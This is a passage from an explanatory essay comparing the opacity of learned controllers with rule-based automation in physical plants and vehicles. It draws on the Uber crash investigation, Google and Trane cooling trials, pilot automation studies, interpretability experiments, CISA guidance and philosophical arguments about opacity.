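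Because someone wrote these rules, an investigator can estimate what changing each one would have done. The software also allowed the deceleration to grow by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that limit, braking straight away would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later dropped the one-second delay and raised the limit to 20. With both changes, and the maximum deceleration still at 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough figures assume the brakes respond perfectly, but they show the effect of each rule separately.

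The labels have no comparable explanation. Trained networks typically do the job of labelling objects from sensor data, and NTSB mentions that such driving systems rely on machine learning, so this was probably the learned part. NTSB gives two reasons why the system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The first is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. This explains the wrong path better than the wrong label, because NTSB also writes that the system could predict such a crossing for someone it kept labelling as a pedestrian. The second is that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply equally to any wrong label.

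An engineer with the saved version could delete the bicycle from the recorded sensor data, run the software again and see whether the label changed to "pedestrian". If it did, she would know that the bicycle had caused the wrong label, but not why. She might suspect that the training data contained few people pushing bicycles.

Uber tested its fix by running a newer version on the sensor data from the crash. It told NTSB that the new version correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own result for a single scene. The new version also contained several changes, so the result does not show which change corrected the label.

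Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, by simulating 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The NTSB concluded that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which is a weakness, but varying the scene gives some idea of whether a fix works beyond the one case that prompted it.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and found that Uber's poor management of safety risks had contributed. As with the blackout, investigators could assign responsibility without a complete account of the software.

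### Why did it learn that?

The 2023 failure happened because a manufacturer had forgotten to include some logic. Explaining a trained network's failure means answering two questions, and replaying the failure answers only one.

The network described earlier learned the pump rule from a log with readings only every 5 points. It starts the pump at 84%, which can let the level pass 90%. An investigator with the saved weights and logged readings can reproduce every decision. But if she asks why the pump was still off at 83.9%, the calculation shows only that the output was slightly below zero, which is correct but useless as an explanation.

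The training log is more helpful, because she can see that it has no readings between 80% and 85%. She can test whether this gap was the cause by training another 50 networks on the same log with different seeds. If the levels at which they start the pump are spread evenly between 80% and 85%, about 20 of the 50 will start it above 83%, which is too late. That would explain how such a fault could arise, and she can fix it by adding readings between 80% and 85%. This copy settled on 84% and another on 81% because of their random starting weights, but she doesn't need to know how those weights led to each level to prevent another overflow.

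This kind of experiment takes little computing for a controller with 33 learned numbers. The robot policy took nearly 16 hours to retrain, so 50 copies would need about 33 days of computing, which is feasible for a serious accident inquiry. The experiment requires the original data, reward and simulator, not just the weights.

The cause is harder to reconstruct when a controller has many inputs. Suppose a learned heating controller closes a valve on a freezing morning and a pipe bursts. The investigator replays the log, changing one reading at a time, and finds that the valve stays open if the electricity price is lower. This shows that the price affected the action, but not why it mattered so much in freezing weather. In the training data, she finds that high prices nearly always came with mild days. That correlation may have nothing to do with the fault. She might also probe the hidden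 units and find one that tracks the price, but this would be another correlation, and the unit may not have affected the valve.

She could add cold days with high prices to the data and retrain. If several new copies all keep the valve open, the explanation is probably right. If only some do, the missing days may be part of the cause, or the extra training may have moved the fault somewhere else. Either way, she can't look for a corrected line of code, as NATS's engineers could. She can replay the morning the pipe burst, run as many variations of it as she has time for, and use a solver to prove what properties it can.

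The plant's engineers can also protect the system without knowing what set off the fault, as the manufacturer did after flight 72. An interlock that keeps the valve open whenever the pipe is close to freezing would prevent this accident, whatever the network had learned about prices. If the same learned error also affects a pump or boiler that nobody has thought to protect, the interlock would not help there.

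## What does the operator face when a learned controller is added to an existing plant?

Plants that add a learned controller usually keep the existing program and its interlocks, and let the learned controller choose only set-points, the target values that ordinary control loops then try to reach. They rely on interlocks working regardless of what chose a valve's position. For example, an interlock can keep a valve open in freezing weather whether or not a learned controller is in use.

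For the tank, a learned controller might choose a new starting level every hour, perhaps to run the pump when electricity is cheap. The written rule would become `IF level > start_level`, and a fixed limit would keep `start_level` between 50% and 83%. A technician could still find the rung and see why the pump is running. But if the starting level was 71% yesterday and is 62% today, she would find no reason for either number in the program, and she mostly couldn't read the learned controller that chose them.

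### From advice to control

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data centre managers decided whether to follow the recommendations. Google announced a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling.

At this stage, an operator saw every change before it happened and could reject it. Operators also learned from the advice, for example that spreading the load over more machines can save energy. But according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

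In 2018, Google let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system picks the best action within a list of safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checks that action against a second list. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the site's written rules then take over. Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with past performance. They had narrowed the range of allowed actions, giving up some savings for safety. All these figures come from the company, and the 30% and the earlier 40% may not measure quite the same thing.

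When a learned controller runs the plant directly, operators often learn of a decision from its effects. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it was "amazing" to see the system use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. He was describing a success, but he evidently hadn't expected the colder water, and if a machine had stopped at the same time, he might reasonably have called the colder water a fault.

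DeepMind and Google then tried a similar method in two buildings run with Trane, a maker of building control systems. One was a university's cooling plant, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings every five minutes. Several layers share the work:

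| Layer | What it decides | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps | Ten neural networks, retrained every day, and a written search procedure |
| Rule inside the learned system | How many chillers run | Rules the researchers wrote |
| Building management system | Whether a setting is safe, and whether to change it | Trane's program |
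| Each chiller's own controls | How to reach the set temperature | The manufacturer's program |

To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rule-based sequence for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. This method gives better evidence than a comparison with past performance. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based sequence beforehand, so the gain over an untuned plant might be larger. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer options.

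Few buildings seem to have gone further. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane trials as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out that the system is a form of predictive control. That distinction matters little to an operator, since trained networks make the forecasts either way. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) write in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that field deployments remain rare, although they cite companies that report savings across whole portfolios of buildings.

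Other industries seem to use machine learning mostly for prediction and advice. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. Its examples include predicting when equipment needs maintenance and alerting operators to early signs of trouble. It also includes modern PLCs, some of which run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. The list mixes established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

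### A chiller stops at night

A chiller cools the water that circulates through a building and passes the heat to a second loop of water, which cooling towers cool outdoors. Making this tower water colder takes more power in the towers but lets the chiller use less. In the Trane trials, the learned controller often set the tower water colder than the rule-based sequence did, which used a fixed temperature setting.

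The learned controller also set a chiller to 47°F, which looked like a mistake because the water supplied to the building had an upper limit of 45°F (7.2°C). That limit was measured in a common pipe, and the sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe. A chiller set to 45°F therefore delivered 43°F water, and the 47°F setting delivered water at exactly 45°F.

Both habits are real, but the following fault and its numbers are invented. One cool night, the learned controller sets the chilled water to 47°F and the tower water to 60°F. A protective rule stops the chiller when the tower water is less than 14°F warmer than the chilled water, because the refrigerant then circulates too weakly. The chiller's sensor measures a difference of 13°F, so the chiller trips. The rule-based sequence always set the chilled water to 45°F and the tower water to 70°F, a difference of 25°F,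 and nobody on the night shift has seen this alarm before.

Every layer, including the protective rule, has behaved as its builders intended. In one of the trial buildings, the learned controller could choose from 40 to 52°F for the chilled water and from 40 to 100°F for the tower water, and both set-points are inside those ranges. But nobody gave the learned controller a limit on the difference between the two temperatures, because the old sequence never came close to needing one.

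The operator opens the chiller's program and quickly finds the rung that stopped it. She checks the set-points and sees 47°F, although the limit is 45°F. She concludes that the learned controller broke its limit, and switches to the rule-based sequence. The chiller restarts and runs normally. This seems to confirm her explanation, but the water in the pipe never went above 45°F. The switch changed both temperatures at once, so the chiller would have restarted whichever one was to blame.

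The next day, a technician notices that the two sensors disagree and recalibrates the one in the chiller. The repair is sensible, but it causes the next fault because a set-point of 47°F now produces water at 47°F. On a warmer night, the learned controller chooses 47 again, the supply breaks its limit, and the building management system automatically returns control to the written rules. The controller may take some time to adapt even though it retrains daily. After a month of operation, the roughly 288 examples from one day with the recalibrated sensor make up only about 3% of its training data. The operator has now seen two failures with the same odd number on the screen, and her first explanation is right for only one of them.

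With good records, an engineer can work out what happened. She can plot one sensor against the other, as Luo and colleagues did, and find the 2°F gap without looking at the networks' weights. She can also learn a good deal about why the controller chose 60°F. Its program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings within the written limits. The networks predict the energy use and future sensor readings for each, and the program discards any whose predicted readings would break a limit. It then normally picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks disagree. The engineer can compare the forecasts for 60°F and 70°F and see that 60°F scored better. The reason for the forecast itself is in the weights, but the known physics of tower water suggests a plausible explanation.

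The operator needs a log that covers more than the set-points. In the trials, the controller used 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, to explore, trying actions that looked promising but uncertain in order to learn from them. An operator can't tell these experiments from ordinary choices unless the log marks them. The building management system could also change a setting before passing it on, so the log has to show both what the controller requested and what the chiller received. Since the weights change daily, someone also has to keep each day's copy.

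The correction is one written limit, which requires the tower water to be at least 16°F warmer than the chilled water. Such limits can also cause problems. The trial controllers had to respect 59 limits on their settings and 24 on sensor readings, which facility managers had never needed to write down before. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the rule-based sequence took over. The researchers also noticed that the old sequence was breaking some of the limits set for the learned controller, and they relaxed those limits.

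Two rule-based layers could have caused the same trip. If a consultant had added a rule that lowers the tower water to 58°F on cool nights, with the chilled water still at 45°F, the difference would again have been 13°F and the chiller would have stopped. The operator might have been as confused at first, but she could have looked up the rule that night and seen which condition had triggered it. With the learned controller, she has to wait for an engineer who can query the networks.

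### Pilots and written rules

Experiments on airline pilots suggest that the comparison so far is often too optimistic in assuming that an operator would understand the consultant's rule once she found it. A flight management system is a computer that flies an aircraft along a programmed route and controls its speed and height. It follows rules that engineers wrote and switches between modes, or ways of controlling the aircraft, partly on command and partly by itself.

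In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots questions such as which mode the display would show next. They based the tasks on problems that pilots had reported in an earlier survey or run into during training.

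Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. But more than 14 performed poorly on some less common ones. In one, they had to explain how they would abandon a takeoff at about 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers towards takeoff thrust, so if the pilot pulls them back without switching it off, they move forward again. Above 64 knots, it stops moving the levers and the pilot can move them freely.

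This rule isn't secret and fits in two sentences, but it is hard because the same action has different results depending on a mode that the pilot has to keep track of while doing other things. The researchers blamed both gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system and "opaque interfaces" that gave weak feedback about what it was doing. They cite three questions that pilots commonly ask about cockpit automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The chiller operator would probably ask the same questions.

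The study shows that experienced professionals can use rule-based automation daily without being able to predict it in unusual situations. Designers could have reduced this opacity with better displays and training, so in the comparison with learned controllers it counts as a result of neglect. The study doesn't show how often pilots get confused on ordinary flights, because the sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and the researchers deliberately tested known weak points.

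Sarter and Woods also found that when things got complicated or time was short, some pilots would "escape" from the route computer to a simpler control panel. Building operators apparently do something similar with learned controllers. Zech and colleagues write that operators disable systems they don't trust, and that one bad episode, such as flickering lights, can be enough. Their paper draws on two Austrian research projects and does not claim a formal empirical method, so this is informed opinion. If they are right, a confusing explanation on the night of the trip could lead the operator to disable the controller, and the building would lose its 9% or 13% savings for good.

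### Does it help to show people the logic?

An operator who could see the learned controller's reasoning might be better at noticing its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in four experiments with 3,800 people, though they used apartment prices instead of machinery.

In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Most had help from a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others, and some saw the formula with its numbers while others saw only its prediction. Everyone with a formula saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between these groups came from the presentation.

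People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its good advice no more closely than others did. The formula predicted far too high a price for two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

The later experiments suggest that this happened because people who were busy with the numbers failed to notice that the apartment itself was strange. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the gap between participants who saw the formula and those who didn't almost disappeared.

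The participants were not trained operators, and a wrong guess about an apartment cannot flood a building. But the formula did not help people catch errors, even though it was far easier to read than any network. For the chiller, this suggests that a short warning such as "the two water temperatures are closer than at any time in the past year" might help the operator more than a full account of how the networks scored each combination. Such a warning needs only the plant's records, so it would work equally well for a rule-based sequence.

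Work on explanations for air traffic controllers is at a much earlier stage. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer one simulated aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the network can turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keep its heading. To explain its choices, they calculated a saliency map of the network's six inputs, using the same kind of sensitivity analysis that Bezold and colleagues used on compressors.

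On a sample flight, the coordinates of the no-fly zone mattered most when the aircraft was near it, and the distance to the target mattered most towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues take this as a sign that the network shifts its attention from safety to the goal. However, in the set-up they describe, the zone is always in the same place. Its coordinates never changed during training, so the network could not learn how to respond to a different position, and it could have learned the same route without those inputs. A human controller who saw these results might believe that the system was tracking the zone and would avoid it if it moved, but the experiment provides no evidence for this.

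The researchers evaluated the network's flights and maps without having human controllers use them, and they plan to move on to more realistic traffic. They note that EASA distinguishes explanations for developers, users and the people who later maintain or oversee a system. The saliency map is probably more useful to a developer, who would know that the zone never moves.

None of these studies asked the same people to diagnose faults in both kinds of controller, so their results can't be used to compare the two. Sarter and Woods tested only rule-based automation, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested price formulas. A direct test would give each technician a simulated plant and a series of faults, half with a rule-based sequence choosing the set-points and half with a learned controller. The researchers would measure how long each diagnosis took and whether the repair lasted, because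 a reasonable repair can cause the next failure, as it did with the recalibrated sensor.

### Can anyone write the manual?

An operator's manual describes what a machine normally does, what its alarms mean and how to take over. For the pump, the manual needs only one line giving the two thresholds, whether the controller is the written rule or the network. Whoever writes the manual for the network would have to run the 2,002 cases instead of reading the code, but the operator wouldn't notice any difference.

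Much of the manual for the cooling controller is just as easy to write, because people wrote that part of the system. It could list the 12 settings and their ranges, the limits, and the rules for how many chillers run. It could also explain when the learned controller switches off. In the trials, it did so when it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or could not find a permitted action, and the researchers or Trane could also switch it off. Someone at Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

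The manual can't easily specify which tower temperature the controller will choose on a given night. Someone could run the networks over a grid of outdoor temperatures and cooling loads and print a table, but the choice also depends on dozens of other readings, and retraining might make the table wrong the next day. A computer could reprint it every morning, but an operator can't get used to a manual that keeps changing. The manual for the rule-based sequence could list a tower water temperature of 70°F, which would be true until someone edited the program.

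A set of checks developed by Luo and colleagues could make a more lasting manual possible. Early versions of their networks ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the weather and load alone. The old sequence had hardly varied its settings, so the data contained little information about their effects. The researchers then worked with cooling experts to collect a few dozen relationships that the predictions should follow. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the load is around 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) but less when it is around 800 tons. They tested each new model against these relationships, and the combined score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

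A manual could list these relationships in plain language, and the tests would check them after each retraining. If the manual listed one chiller as having lower forecast running costs at low load, an operator could check this against the plant. But the score is an average, so a model could pass overall and still get one relationship wrong. The tests also cover only the forecasts, not the final choice of settings. The manual would omit anything no expert had thought to test, including the minimum difference between the two water temperatures.

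Rule-based automation doesn't always come with a good manual either. At many of the German-speaking companies in Dong and colleagues' survey, functional descriptions arrived late or engineers had to ask for them. Most pilots in the experiment could not apply a two-sentence rule, although they had finished or nearly finished training on the aircraft.

### What the security agencies advise

The guidance from CISA and its partners advises the owners of power stations, waterworks and similar plants, and sets no legal requirements. It concentrates on machine learning, including large language models. But it describes ladder logic as a kind of AI that doesn't use machine learning, and notes that owners may also apply the advice to such systems.

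The agencies list lack of explainability as a risk because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct. They expect this to complicate troubleshooting and lengthen recovery after a failure, though they don't estimate by how much. They suggest that owners look for interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but note that these tools are meant to help AI developers and say it is unclear whether they would be adequate in a plant. The apartment and air traffic studies somewhat support that caution.

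Most of the practical advice concerns the layers around the model. The agencies advise owners to log the model's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. With such a log, the chiller's operator could see at once which layer had chosen 47°F. They also advise training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. Comparing the chiller's reading with the one in the pipe would have revealed the 2°F gap on the first night. The agencies also warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

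Another recommendation is to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, which is difficult to follow literally. The controller in the Trane trials made 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent one minute on each would need almost five hours. Google's operators had already found that approving and carrying out advice took too much work. The agencies offer a more workable version, in which people step in only when a reading or setting crosses a threshold. If that rule had also covered any combination of settings the plant had never used, the operator would have had to approve 47°F and 60°F before the chiller tripped, but she would still have needed to know why that combination might be a problem.

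Finally, owners should be able to return any process using AI to traditional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance when to do so. Both Google and Trane built this in. The agencies also warn that people who depend on AI lose the skills they need when it fails. The written program can become outdated too. If engineers replace a chiller or rescale a sensor while the learned controller is running the plant, a sequence that hasn't run for two years may no longer suit the plant, much as Knight Capital's old code no longer suited its order system.

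The Trane trials avoided this problem by accident, because the rule-based sequence ran every other day. A plant could keep its fallback working by running it one day a month. If the learned controller saves about 10%, the savings lost that day would be roughly 0.3% of the month's cooling energy. Operators would also get regular practice with the rules they rely on when something goes wrong.

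## Is this a new kind of opacity, or more of the old kind?

Running the written program one day a month gives a plant a fallback, but it doesn't show which patterns in the data the learned controller relies on. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance is new. Some think deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, is opaque in a way no earlier technology was. Others think old software has always had the same problem, or that the real trouble lies with the people who choose and own these systems.

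### How it learned and what it learned

The case for novelty separates the question of how training turned random numbers into working weights from the question of what the network learned, meaning which patterns in the data its outputs now depend on. Boge and Grünke's *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon* describes two experiments, each relevant to only one of these questions.

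The experiment on how networks learn used small networks, with one to seven hidden layers, that had to answer yes or no to patterns of 12 points on a sphere. During training, the experimenters measured how much each layer's values revealed about the input and the right answer, which didn't require them to decide what the points stood for. The layers first gained information about the answer, then over a much longer period lost information about the input, apparently because the task didn't need it. Later researchers found that this loss depends heavily on the formula each unit applies to its sum, so it is not a general law of training.

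In the experiment on what networks learn, physicists found out which quantities mattered without inspecting the network's weights. They trained the network to separate simulated particle collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. They then reweighted the data so that one quantity, such as the mass reconstructed from the debris, could no longer help, and measured how much worse the network did. For one version of the particle, the network then did no better than chance, but for another it did better than chance until the physicists also removed information about the angles at which the debris flew off.

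Under this argument, two sources of opacity are independent if people can reduce each using its own set of variables, and the two sets describe different features of the process. The experiment with points used facts about layers, while the collision experiment used physical quantities and a score. Not knowing what a network learned is therefore not just part of not knowing how it learned.

The claim that learned networks bring a new kind of opacity also depends on a premise about computer simulations. Someone who writes a simulation starts with a concept of her target, such as a tank with an inflow, and calculates data from it. Someone who trains a network starts with data and has to work out afterwards what in the world the network's success depends on. If a simulation gives a surprising result, the reason lies somewhere in the equations and code that people wrote. On this view, a simulation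 can be opaque in how it reaches its result, but it has no equivalent of the opacity about what a network has learned.

The criterion also applies easily to controllers. In the Trane trials, the researchers explained the odd 47°F set-point by finding a 2°F gap between two sensors, which is a fact about the plant rather than the controller's weights.

Independence alone does not show that anything is new, though, because an old-fashioned automatic tuner also meets the criterion. Suppose the tank has a variable-speed pump, and the controller raises the speed by *K* percentage points for every point by which the level is too high. A classic tuning procedure raises *K* until the level swings up and down steadily, then halves it. If one percentage point of speed changes the level by *k* points a minute, and the pump responds after a delay of *L* minutes, the procedure ends at

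*K* = π/(4*kL*).

For this tank *k* is 0.025, so a two-minute delay gives a *K* of about 15.7. The tuner's steps and the swings would explain how it reached that value, while the size of the tank, the power of the pump and the delay would explain what the value reflects. The two explanations use separate variables, and engineers have tuned controllers in this way since the 1940s.

An engineer who finds that *K* has dropped to 7.9 can use the tuner's formula to work out that the delay has doubled, probably because the pump is worn. She can do this because someone had a concept of the tank before the tuning began. Nobody has such a formula for the 0.7 that multiplies unit 4 in the pump network.

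The premise about simulations is also weaker than it looks. The engineers of ACAS X began with an explicit model of two aircraft, yet the system's advice for aircraft at the same height surprised experts, who evidently didn't know everything the table reflected. They could find out what they had missed by changing one named assumption at a time, such as the penalty for an advisory.

Controllers trained in a simulator are closer to this case than to the physicists' networks. They can exploit only what someone put into the simulator, including the mistakes, and an engineer can delete a suspect feature and train again. A controller that learns from a plant's own logs fits the argument better, because the logs may contain a pattern that nobody has named, just as nobody had named the 2°F gap until someone plotted it.

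Even then, plants rarely meet the conditions under which the argument implies the most harm. The gap between discovery and understanding should be widest when scientists explore without a theory, the network trains on unlabelled data, the finding is unexpected, and explaining it would take concepts that nobody has yet. The owner of a cooling plant wants cold water at low cost, her engineers write the reward, and the physics of chillers is long established. A pattern the controller uses may be missing from the engineers' notes, but it is probably in the textbooks. A car that steers by camera is a harder case, because no textbook describes which patterns of pixels show a bicycle.

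Boge and Grünke doubt that any of this is new. They imagine Laplace's demon, a being that can carry out any calculation and so could follow every step of a simulation or a training run. Humans can't follow those steps because their capacity is limited. Boge and Grünke suspect that even the demon might fail to find the physical theory that explains a network's success. But they conclude that every kind of opacity they identify is continuous with ordinary science, where people often use instruments they only partly understand. When physicists added a layer to the ATLAS particle detector at CERN, they had to compare collision data with simulations to find out exactly what material was in it, down to the capacitors. The demon would also have less trouble with a controller than with a new particle, because if the laws of the plant are known, it could run the controller from every starting point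 and see what the tank does.

### One property at a time

*Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, by Facchini and Termine, describes the difference between rules and weights in terms of meaning. It distinguishes three main kinds of opacity. Access opacity is limited knowledge of how a system is built and works. Link opacity concerns the thing a system models, as when a network predicts an illness but gives no information about what causes it. Semantic opacity arises when a system stores information in a format that prevents people from giving it a meaning. The symbols in a rule-based system refer to things, as `level` refers to the liquid in the tank, whereas the weights in a network are set to values that keep its errors small.

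They also argue that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a network more transparent than a set of rules, because it works somewhat like a brain. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a readable decision tree as opaque as a network, since neither describes the mechanism. Similarly, an operator who asks why a controller let a tank overflow needs to know different things about its weights than an auditor who asks what else could make the tank overflow.

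To test whether a lack of meaning or something else makes a network opaque, one can take a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, give it one property of neural networks, and check whether they can still read it. Philosophers have applied this test to five properties. For each, they ask whether it is enough to hide why a model gives the output it does, and whether it is enough to hide how training produced the model's numbers.

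| Property | A readable model or formula that has it | Enough to hide why it gives an output? | Enough to hide how training set its numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many parts | None | Yes | No |
| Quantities that vary smoothly | A tree that asks whether someone is taller than six feet | No | No |
| Nonlinear formulas | Income tax with a higher rate above a threshold | No | No |
| Intermediate quantities with no assigned meaning | A small program that sorts customers into unnamed groups | No | No |
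| Training in steps, one batch of examples after another | A small network with no hidden layer | No | Yes, if the order can change the result |

The result for meaning contradicts the idea that weights are unreadable because they refer to nothing. People often combine quantities, as when they multiply volume by density to get mass, and a small decision tree that tests a combined quantity is still readable. A unit that combines hundreds of inputs is hard to read because there are so many of them.

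Even a rule-based model can be so large that people can't see why it acts as it does. Nobody can keep a decision tree with millions of branches in mind. But anyone can find out where a particular branch came from, because the usual training methods for trees set each branch from a statistic over the data, which a person can recalculate.

Training hides the origin of a network's numbers because it proceeds in steps whose order affects the result. Suppose training sets a single number, the level at which the pump starts, and begins at 90%. Whenever the current setting disagrees with a logged example, training moves it toward the level in that example by 1.25 times the distance between them. In the log, the pump was off at 78%, on at 81% and on at 84%. If 84 comes before 81, the setting drops to 82.5% and then to 80.6%. If 81 comes first, it drops to 78.75% and stays there. Both settings agree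 with the whole log, and nobody can tell from either one alone which example came first. A method that takes the midpoint between 78 and 81 would give 79.5% in any order.

Anyone who has kept the order of the examples can redo these calculations and recover what happened at each training step, but the complete record would be too long to read. The larger chemical-process network has 33,024 weights and biases between its layers, so 100,000 training steps would make about 3.3 billion separate changes. Reading them at one a second would take 105 years.

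Rule-based plants have numbers like this too. An engineer who adjusts a gain by trial and error at a customer's site, and stops when the machine runs well enough, leaves a value that depends on where she started. She may not write down the values she tried.

If this analysis is right, any model can be opaque in the ways that networks are. But a model's opacity depends on how many parts a reader has to consider together to answer her question, rather than on its total size. She needs only a few parts to explain any one decision in the program with 30 alarm checks or the tree with 499 questions, and the number can stay small even in a very long program with good modules. In an ordinary network, the number grows with the network's size because every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A rule-based program of the same size may have this problem too, but it doesn't have to.

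The test also adds one property at a time, so it could miss an effect that appears only when several occur together. The best reply is that some collections of decision trees also train in steps, use unnamed quantities and grow large, yet small ones are readable. Nobody on this side of the argument has found a small model whose actions can't be explained. Running the pump network through a spreadsheet shows why it acts as it does, so it is not a counterexample, though it looks like one at first.

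### Programs that nobody understands

Complaints about incomprehensible computers are much older than deep learning. In 1967 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that programmers may not fully know when the procedures in their programs will call one another, and that after many fixes they can no longer predict what will happen. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, also a computer scientist, warned that people were making decisions with programs that no one understood any longer. He argued that because nobody dared to change such programs much, they could only grow, and that growing reliance on them made them seem more legitimate. *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) quotes both men. Neither was writing about trained networks, and their descriptions also fit Knight Capital's order router.

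In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg made the more specific argument that climate models accumulate so many adjustments that scientists can no longer trace the success or failure of the whole model to any one part. Such a model joins separate models of the air, the oceans and so on. Its builders adjust each one until it works with the others, and later versions keep the adjustments. Some of these have no basis in physics. For example, an early simulation of the atmosphere became unstable because of the way the computer approximated the equations. Akio Arakawa fixed this by making the simulated air conserve kinetic energy, although real air loses some of it as heat.

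The same thing can happen in a plant. Suppose a flow meter in a water works reads 10% too high, and an engineer corrects the dose by cutting the dosing factor from 1 to 0.91. When a technician later fits an accurate meter, the plant underdoses by 9%. Before the repair, someone who checked each part against its specification would have found two faults in a plant that worked. In a plant with dozens of such corrections, removing one to see what it does would be about as informative as switching off unit 1 in the pump network.

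Boge and Grünke reply with the example of the ATLAS simulation, where up to about a million lines of code can bear on a single result, more than anyone can read. But physicists built the code from parts that each represent some piece of physics, and daily tests check the parts singly and together. Where two parts could produce the same particles, the physicists worked out the overlap and added a rule that rejects the duplicates. The roughly 250,000 lines written specifically for ATLAS come with about 70,000 lines of comments. Boge and Grünke admit that the documentation is often sloppy, and they rely mostly on what the collaboration has written about itself. Still, their account suggests that a very large program can stay well organized.

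Lo also grants that programmers usually understand the logic of each piece of a program well, even when they can't follow the whole. This is the best reply to Weizenbaum. The programs he described began as parts that somebody understood, and became incomprehensible as people patched them and left. A determined team can sometimes reverse this, as Ontario Hydro did when it redesigned the Darlington software. The parts of an ordinary network never had separate jobs, so a team can't restore it to an earlier state that people understood in this way.

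That history doesn't prove the result is different in kind. The Sokoban network also began as random numbers, and researchers still found channels in it that mark routes. If a patched program and a trained network were equally large and tangled, an investigator might not care how each got that way. Lenhard and Winsberg's argument shows that rule-based code can lose the property people most often cite to distinguish it from networks, that it can be studied part by part. It doesn't show how many control programs have lost this property.

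### Who chose the opacity?

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, thinks the debate is misdirected. People build every system for a purpose, and whoever installs one has decided that it is good enough for that purpose. Outsiders can therefore ask for the goals, requirements, trade-offs and evidence behind the decision, and they can study the system's inputs, outputs and effects. No system is wholly inscrutable in this sense. When the people affected by a system can't get answers, he blames the power of those who control it. He doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, because aviation has many complex systems with robust safety guarantees. If someone applies machine learning to data without asking what the result should capture, and harm follows, he would call it malpractice.

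This is sound advice for a plant. The owner who lets a learned controller choose the pump's starting level should be able to produce the limit of 83%, the calculation behind it and the tests that checked it. Kroll also distrusts explanations of single decisions, because a plausible story can lend support to a bad system. The saliency map that seemed to show a network attending to a no-fly zone, when the zone never moved, is an example of such a story.

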